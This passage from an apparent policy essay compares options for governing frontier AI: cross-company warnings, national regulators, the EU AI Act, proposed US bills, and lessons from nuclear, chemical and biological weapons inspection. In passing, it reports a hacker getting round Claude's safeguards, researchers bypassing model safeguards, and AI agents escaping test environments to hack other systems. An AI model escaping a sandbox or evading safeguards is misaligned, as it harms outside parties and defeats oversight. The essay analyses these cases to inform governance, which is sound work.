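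On September 15, five days after Anthropic published its report, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters (Corder, 2026, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*). By the end of the month, a teenage suspect was in custody in Jordan and is reportedly helping the FBI find other members (Greig, 2026, *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*). None of these accounts credits Anthropic's information with the arrests, so it is unclear how much the company helped.

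The arrests came slowly and did not stop the group immediately. KrebsOnSecurity, a news site about computer crime, had publicly identified the Jordanian suspect ten months earlier. It also reports that the remaining members stepped up their attacks in the days after the Dutch arrest and stole sensitive data from the FBI itself. Bans also have limits, because some of the hackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made their activity look like the customers' own. One stolen key kept working for about three weeks.

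Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The figures include only the accounts Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

Criminals can also move between companies. Tech Brew (2026) describes an attack in which Claude flagged a hacker's requests as malicious, but the hacker got round its safeguards and apparently turned to ChatGPT for more help. Both companies took action, but nobody had identified the attacker at the time. Suppose three AI companies each catch a given hacker 80% of the time. If they don't share information, a hacker who tries all three has a 49% chance of getting past at least one. If the first company to catch the hacker warns the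 others, and they act on the warning, that chance falls to 20%. Companies can share warnings without a treaty. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for example, reports that a lead from WhatsApp helped the company find a network of scammers in Cambodia who may have contacted hundreds of people.

Police already work together across borders. Interpol can circulate a red notice, which asks police everywhere to find and hold a wanted person, though each country decides whether to act on it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, pools intelligence and helps coordinate raids. The US Department of Justice describes a 14-country operation in which the FBI, Europol and others took over LeakBase, a large online forum for cybercriminals, and seized its users' private messages as evidence. Interpol and Europol can help catch a gang that uses AI without knowing anything about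 training runs.

The UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, would widen this cooperation. It requires members to outlaw hacking and online fraud, keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, and help each other obtain electronic evidence, which could include an AI company's records of a user's requests. More than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it takes effect only after 40 have ratified it. Human rights groups worry that authoritarian governments will use it to pursue their critics, since members can request evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison.

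A limit on frontier AI would probably not have prevented the cases in Anthropic's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* points out that, apart from one case of distillation, the cases did not involve the company's most capable models.

### What national regulators can already do

Governments can act faster against an AI company than against an anonymous hacker. On June 12, 2026, about a day after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to them. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off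 for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

By comparison, the IAEA's Board took 15 months to send Iran's case to the Security Council after finding the country in non-compliance in June 2025. But Anthropic is an American company and obeys American orders. Iran could refuse to comply, and the Commerce Department could not have switched off a model in Beijing.

Rasser wants national control but thinks the June order was a poor example of it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings. The legal basis was also weak, because the government relied on export law, and a foreigner who sends a question to a model on an American server never receives the model itself. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks. Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the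 security of frontier models, with clear emergency powers and protection against pressure from industry and politicians. Allied countries could later accept each other's reviews.

The European Union has a firmer legal basis. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

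The European Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to American companies even without the US government's agreement, because the companies want to sell in Europe. The powers are less useful against a model that its owner never sells there. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests that went wrong. If they are right, the Commission can police finished products but not the dangerous work of building and testing new ones.

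In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. None is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they would go:

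| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

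Approval before release would not have covered the internal prototype in OpenAI's July accident, though evaluators inside the company might have questioned the test before it began. National law can also be slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, developers will by then need about a fifth as much computation to reach the same level of ability.

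AI companies accept part of the case for national regulators. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal framework that builds on the approaches of California, New York and Illinois, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main federal body for frontier safety.

Critics of the industry want the government to do more than codify what the companies already do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's plan for AI companies to voluntarily host outside evaluators. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched or to apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate, where he has seen entry-level posts advertised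 at around $400,000 a year.

This is a good argument for legal force, but a civil servant in Washington and an international inspector in Vienna would face the same temptation. Any regulator probably needs high salaries or strict rules about changing jobs.

### The objection from concentrated power

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known argument against strict control. They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, bans on open-weight models, and licensing requirements for training models above a compute threshold.

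Critics of a world agency worry most that limits on who can build capable AI would have to keep getting harsher. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so inspectors who start with a few giant data centres would have to watch smaller and smaller computers to keep the same abilities out of reach. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would already apply from 16 chips, a number a university department could own, and would let inspectors examine the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Whoever ran such a system could learn a great deal about who is researching what.

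In the version of the treaty with a two-member council, a developer in India would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, even though companies in both countries compete with it. Requiring licences could also protect the large companies that are already ahead, because they can afford the lawyers and paperwork. If only a few models remain, a flaw in one affects everything built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and they prefer several regulators to one in charge of everything.

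Microsoft now makes a similar argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. It argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Many of the signers sell chips, computing time or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in keeping such models available. This makes the long list of signers less impressive, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

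In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want strict AI controls to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where researchers can move. Scher and colleagues give an answer that includes tracking where AI researchers work.

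Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can detect a suspicious pattern across many messages. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires work by many bodies and that the US government has so far done little of it.

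One reply from supporters of an inspectorate is that it could monitor far fewer projects. Baker and colleagues would cover only those that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt the university. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the threshold will have to fall. That is true if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands permanently. But a limit on the largest projects can still slow the frontier, if that is the aim, even though smaller developers eventually reach where it used to be.

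National control can concentrate power too. In June, one American cabinet secretary caused two models to go offline for customers worldwide, who had no say. An international body with published rules and more than one government on its council might be harder for one politician to misuse.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger was higher with five teams than with two. A policy that increases competition could therefore make society less dependent on one flawed AI model but also make the competitors more reckless.

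The deepest disagreement is about what AI will become. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. In that case, hospitals and schools might not have time to improve their defences, and an AI that escaped its makers' control might do damage that nobody could recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their recommendations, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But they consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

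Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that a system that followed its instructions too literally would fail early tests, and that its makers would then redesign it. OpenAI's July accident partly fits this, since Nolan reports that OpenAI afterwards deactivated the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access to it. But the test had already harmed another company, so testing is not always as safe as Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

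### Where national control falls short

Police depend on the country where the suspect lives. The ShinyHunters suspects were in places whose authorities work with the FBI. In June, Montenegro arrested an Iranian-Turkish man whom American authorities accuse of hacking that did some $3.4 billion of damage (Connor, 2026, *Montenegro arrests Iran-linked hacker wanted by US*). That month, police in Georgia caught a Russian and a Ukrainian accused of running a money-laundering service for ransomware gangs, according to a notice from the FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the American bank deposit insurer. If suspects like these stay in a country that won't hand them over, the police may never reach them.

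Anthropic's September report describes a hacking group that the company traced to the Chinese city of Changsha, identifying two members as university students. The group had targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but the report mentions no arrests. A world AI agency would not have helped much, because inspectors with access to data centres couldn't arrest the students either. Only a promise by China to prosecute them or hand them over would have made a difference, and an ordinary police treaty could include that promise.

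Police can do even less when the culprit is a state. Anthropic also found a group that used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, with methods it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. In February, Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the model had refused to help one user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that this operator used more than one AI model, so one company's refusal may only have inconvenienced them. Interpol can do little about such cases because its constitution forbids it to get involved in political or military matters.

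Restricting a state's use of AI models is even harder for a provider when the state is its own. Rasser recounts that in March 2026, after Anthropic asked for restrictions on the use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A regulator in the same administration would be in a weak position to take the company's side.

Open-weight models cause a different problem, because no provider can ban the user or switch the model off. Microsoft and its co-signers concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them. Controls at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI therefore work only until an open model catches up. In December 2026, Raschka estimated that open models were about three months behind overall. In cybersecurity they were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).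 With that delay, a hacking ability that appeared in a closed model in April would be free to download by October or November.

The benefit of those months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose that a new model can find flaws in a company's software, and that early access lets the company fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. The company would have fixed about 65% of them after three months and about 89% after six and a half. A small hospital that needs six months to fix half would have fixed only 29% and 53% by the same points. The delay is therefore most useful to organisations that are already good at security, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for helping the others.

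A government could forbid its own companies to publish the weights of dangerous models. But the best open-weight model in December 2026 came from Moonshot in Beijing, so an American ban would not cover it and would leave American users with fewer choices. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that even Anthropic, which did not sign the Microsoft letter, says it has never advocated a ban. Any limit on publishing weights would need at least China's cooperation, so this is where national control most needs an international agreement.

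National law also does little about distrust between governments. An American regulator may know exactly what OpenAI is training, but this won't reassure the Chinese government unless someone it trusts can check the regulator's findings. In the earlier example of two rivals, restraint depended on the chance that each side would catch the other racing. A regulator that reports only to its own government doesn't change that chance. National regulators and police are therefore well suited to dealing with criminals and careless companies, but they are a poor way to prevent a race between states.

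### Four questions that divide the positions

People who favour an inspectorate, a lead, small steps or national law disagree partly about values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. They also disagree about four matters on which there is some evidence:

1. **Do inspectors catch cheating?** Supporters of an inspectorate need the answer to be yes, and early enough to matter. People who would rather keep a lead expect a determined government to hide what it is doing.
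2. **Can outsiders inspect AI work at all?** Chips and data centres are visible, but code, ideas and the purpose of a computation are not. If inspectors can't check these without learning valuable secrets, small steps and national law may be all that governments can agree on.
3. **Can competing firms keep to a shared limit?** If they can, governments may have time to negotiate. If they can't, someone with legal force has to set the pace, as Karpf argues.
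4. **Will anyone act when a violation comes to light?** An inspectorate without a response would only record the race. Deterrence by sabotage fails if nobody dares to carry out the threat, and a national regulator is of little use if its government would rather protect its own companies.

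## What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The longest record of inspectors looking for cheats comes from nuclear technology. It starts with a plan that failed before anyone had inspected anything.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up a commission to keep atomic energy peaceful. The American proposal drew heavily on the ideas of Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory. The Americans doubted that a ban with inspections would be enough, because any government with its own nuclear plants could switch them to making bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's nuclear material and run every dangerous plant.

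The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan in June and added a clause that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Soviet leaders hated this, since the veto had been a condition of their joining the UN. The two sides also disagreed about who should go first, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a memoir by Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser. The United States would hand over its know-how first, then its plants and material, and finally its bombs. The authority would start with a survey of the world's uranium, so foreigners would be travelling around the Soviet Union while the Americans still had their bombs.

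The Soviet Union and the United States were each asking the other to give up its main protection first. Soviet leaders kept the locations of their factories secret to protect them from atomic attack, while American leaders relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet counter-proposal was to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and let each government police itself.

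The commission approved the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspections by international staff, who could also carry out special investigations where they suspected a violation. The Western majority turned down this offer, which Goldschmidt thinks was very close to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 20 years later.

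Goldschmidt calls the failure a "tragedy of mutual distrust". Soviet records suggest that ambition also played a part. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his either. A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan, but it would have made it easier to see who was unwilling.

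The delay also made weapons stockpiles harder to verify. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, so it could hardly have hidden a significant number. By the 1980s the superpowers had tens of thousands, and Goldschmidt thought nobody could check a declaration of that many. This is a good argument for counting AI chips soon, since their number is growing fast.

### How safeguards work

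The IAEA has a more modest job than the agency Baruch proposed. Governments keep their nuclear plants, and inspectors check what happens to the material. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these safeguards on all their nuclear material.

A country first declares its material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then audit each plant much as an accountant would audit a warehouse:

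material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured should be zero, but it rarely is, because nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the "significant quantity" at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. With roughly that much of either, the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't protect a plant like that, so inspectors also seal containers and install cameras in the rooms. In 2025 they checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to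 Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Nuclear inspectors don't have to open every container. If a plant has 100 containers and the operator has secretly emptied five, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

How often they need to visit depends on how quickly someone could turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. The glossary gives these estimates, which assume that the factory for doing it already exists:

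| Stolen material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unused compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The thresholds are partly political. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra visits. Negotiators setting a compute threshold for AI would probably face the same problem, because a lower threshold means more sites to monitor.

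Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for tiny particles of uranium and plutonium. These environmental samples can reveal work that a government has left out of its accounts. The agency began using them routinely in the 1990s, after accounting had failed badly in Iraq.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb. Their main method of enriching uranium used huge electromagnets, a technique from the 1940s that most foreign experts considered obsolete. They did some of this work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors did not enter. The agency had a legal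 right to ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information about where to look.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to take the highly enriched uranium out of its declared reactor fuel and build a single bomb. The IAEA itself estimated that unused fuel would take one to three weeks to convert and used fuel one to three months, both much less than the time between inspections. Inspectors came in November and again found everything in order. Allied bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work before Iraq had a weapon.

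After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council made it accept inspections almost anywhere. Inspectors now had tips from a defector and from intelligence agencies. In June 1991 they photographed lorries hurrying the magnets away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September they found papers on bomb design in Baghdad, refused to give them back, and spent four days surrounded in a car park. Yet even with such broad powers, they did not learn about the crash programme until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan.

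The inspectors of the 1980s did the job governments gave them, which was to check a list. American intelligence was not limited to that list, but it also missed most of the programme. The random sampling in the example above has the same weakness, because opening 20 of the 100 containers in one warehouse can't reveal a second warehouse.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had produced less than 100 grams. Inspectors wiped equipment at the plant in Yongbyon and had the dust analysed.

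Plutonium contains a built-in clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, has a half-life of 14.35 years and decays into another element, americium. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After *t* years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is

1 − 2^(−*t*/14.35).

That comes to 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. If all the plutonium at Yongbyon had come from one operation in 1990, every particle should have given about the same date. The samples instead indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

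The declaration was therefore false, but dust can't show whether the hidden plutonium weighed a few grams or several kilograms. To find out, inspectors wanted to see two sites that appeared to hold waste from the plant. American satellite photographs showed that North Koreans had tried to disguise the sites. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its Board and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, left for good in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

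This was the agency's best detective work, and it depended on three things. The treaty had forced North Korea to make a statement that inspectors could test, a friendly government had supplied the photographs, and North Korean officials had probably underestimated what a laboratory could learn from dust. Later cheats would be less likely to make that mistake. Once North Korea shut inspectors out, they could learn very little. They have had no access since 2009 and now rely mainly on satellite images, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. In November 2026 the agency's head reported that the country had built an extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

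### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and inspectors started checking its highly enriched uranium that autumn. De Klerk did not publicly admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993. He then invited the inspectors to go wherever they wanted.

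Inspectors needed to know whether South Africa had declared all the weapons material it had ever made. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of waste, so the uranium-235 going in must equal the total in the product and the waste. If a plant has left 400 tonnes of waste and inspectors misjudge its uranium-235 content by 0.01 of a percentage point, they will be wrong by 40 kg of uranium-235, more than enough for a bomb.

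The inspectors therefore went back through more than a decade of the plant's daily operating records and talked to the people who had run it. They also examined what remained of the weapons programme and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back, although it had destroyed most of its design documents before the announcement.

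The South African case suggests that a government that wants to prove it has given up nuclear weapons can do so if it has kept good records. It is weaker evidence that inspectors could catch a government hiding a weapons program, because South Africa had already taken its bombs apart and was helping the inspectors. An AI company that might have to prove what it did not train should keep its training logs from now on.

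### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, governments accepted that inspectors had to look for nuclear activities that countries had not declared. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its ordinary safeguards. A country that adopts one must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also visit other places to settle a question and take environmental samples.

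These powers would have made it risky for Iraq to use undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less at Iraq's enrichment plants elsewhere, where inspectors would still have needed a tip because the Protocol doesn't let them search a country at will.

The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 144 states with a Protocol in force at the end of June 2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia have since brought the total to at least 146, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) records that South Africa's Protocol has been in force since 2002 and Iraq's since 2012, and that Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. It does not list Brazil or Argentina, which both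 have enrichment technology.

Saudi Arabia has not signed an Additional Protocol either. Its planned nuclear deal with the United States would allow snap inspections with the same two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, which would leave open much of the gap that Iraq used. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called this arrangement "very satisfactory", and noted that many people regard the Protocol as the standard. He is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States to support him, or at least not to veto him.

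Even with a Protocol, inspectors take a long time to clear a country. According to the European Union's statement from June 2026, 75 states had a "broader conclusion", meaning that the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency was still evaluating another 63.

### Which tools could work for AI

People who dismiss an "IAEA for AI" usually compare the two technologies as a whole. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead went through 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She discusses three at length:

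| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility now | Krawec's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collect news, research papers, patents and chip shipping data | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports | Companies publish more about their computing, accidents and outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish some of this, but have to agree to more |
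| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | Needs a central body that can demand it |

The database takes little staff time to run. The IAEA's version collects new items automatically twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the ones about their countries. Epoch AI's work with customs records shows that such information can also reveal a good deal about AI.

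But Krawec rates the tools by how easily someone could introduce them. Ranking them by how much cheating they would catch might nearly reverse the order. A database of public information contains little that a careful government wants to hide, and a company can leave the embarrassing parts out of a voluntary report. Inspectors caught North Korea by testing a compulsory declaration. The hardware list gets its low rating mainly because no AI inspectorate exists, so a treaty that created one would remove most of the objection.

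In one way the list would work better for chips than for plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes items, which inspectors can count, from bulk material such as powders and liquids, which they have to measure. Chips are items, so a list of them would have no 1% measurement error. But some chips might never get onto the list. Epoch AI's July figures imply a world total equivalent to about 44 million H100 chips, so a list that missed one in a thousand would omit the equivalent of 44,000. At the 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip assumed earlier, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days. A run of that size would be 100 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty.

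Many of the 24 tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and these are the hardest to apply to AI. Wiping a chip with a cloth cannot reveal what it computed, even a week ago. Training leaves logs and files, but the owner can alter or delete them, whereas North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays. The nearest substitutes are records that other people hold, such as an electricity company's meter readings or a supplier's invoices. These can show that a building was busy, but not what its chips were computing.

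Inspectors would also have little time to catch a violation. On paper, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so weekly visits would be useless and inspectors would need equipment that monitors it continuously. With a ceiling of 10²⁶, the same data centre would need about 12 days, which is close to the IAEA's shortest estimate of the time needed to make a bomb's metal components. A high threshold is therefore much easier to enforce through inspections than a low one, whatever its other faults.

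Krawec recommends copying the agency's practice of comparing what a state reports, what inspectors find and what outsiders know. This is probably the most useful lesson for AI. In Iraq, the state's reports and the inspectors' findings matched perfectly for years because both were based on the same incomplete list, and it took outsiders to reveal what was missing.

An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, and the IAEA has never had to search either country for a secret bomb programme. Better tools won't remove this political difference. Both countries have Additional Protocols, but these belong to voluntary agreements that don't cover their weapons programmes.

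### Cheating that nobody found

A success rate for inspectors based on known cases would be misleading, because it would leave out any secret programme that nobody discovered. Some of the known cases show how much inspectors can miss. Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design on the black market, and the IAEA learned of it only when Libya gave up the programme in 2003. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 before inspectors knew it was there. Neither Libya nor Syria had an Additional Protocol in force at the time.

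The record also leaves out governments that never started a nuclear weapons program because they expected to be caught. Deterring them may be the inspectors' greatest success, but there is no good way to count them.

How much reassurance a clean report provides therefore depends on how often inspectors catch cheats. Suppose that 5% of countries are cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a clean report lowers the chance that a country is cheating from 5% to about 2.6%. If they catch nine in ten, it falls to about 0.5%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the real one for nuclear weapons.

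Researchers could measure how well inspectors detect forbidden AI training runs before anyone signs a treaty. A company could hide such runs among ordinary work in a test data centre and challenge inspectors to find them. If inspectors found ten hidden runs out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate was above 90%, they would have to find 29 out of 29.

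Inspectors in Iraq did well on everything they were shown, but that doesn't test whether inspectors can find hidden sites, so this needs a separate trial. A government could set up several computing clusters and see whether inspectors found them from customs data, electricity use and satellite images, without being told where they were or how many there were. The hiding team should be allowed to learn from each failure, as a government that was really cheating would.

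## Chemical, biological, missile and test-ban agreements compared

Nobody has run a trial like that for a real treaty. But arms agreements differ greatly in how members check on each other, and comparing them gives a rough idea of what inspection adds.

| Agreement | Rule | Checking | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans biological weapons | Members report on themselves | In force |
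| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have | International inspectors | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Each side inspected the other until 2001 | Ended in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Each side inspected the other until 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |
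| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Would ban all nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Not in force, but the network is running |

### Biological weapons, a ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but no inspectors check that they comply. Instead, members are supposed to submit a yearly report on their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks, and a support office with three full-time staff helps with the process (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

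The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for administering the treaty. But in 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature, it set up Biopreparat to develop biological weapons in secret. More than 50,000 people eventually worked there. They produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some of their germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how big the programme was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

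A large clue had come in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials doubted this, but they had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council.

American and British experts first toured Biopreparat laboratories in January 1991, and that December a Soviet team that included Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, visited American ones. Alibek later wrote that his superiors had justified their programme by insisting that the Americans had one too, and that the trip convinced him the Americans did not.

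Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added compulsory declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried about exposing companies' secrets. Visits thorough enough to find a hidden laboratory would have been even more intrusive for the drug industry. Members set up a new working group in 2022 to reconsider verification, but the treaty still has no inspectors.

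Wasil and colleagues think the treaty failed to expose Biopreparat because nobody could verify what members reported. Inspectors would have had a better chance, but they might still have needed years. UN inspectors in Iraq had very broad powers after 1991, yet it took them until 1995 to get the country to admit it had made biological weapons. Suppliers' records helped them most, because they showed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use.

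### Chemical weapons and the unused search power

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction, and also visit ordinary chemical plants. By June 2014 they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society, but had visited only about 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared.

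On July 7, 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapon in any declared stockpile. The OPCW (2023) reports that 72,304 tonnes had been destroyed since 1997. The United States and Russia both finished years after the treaty's final deadline of 2012, but inspectors could see the work going on, which made it easier to tell whether a government was behind schedule or being dishonest.

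The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Executive Council can block an inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) agree to do so within 12 hours. In the stricter MIRI draft for AI, by contrast, either China or the United States could stop a search alone.

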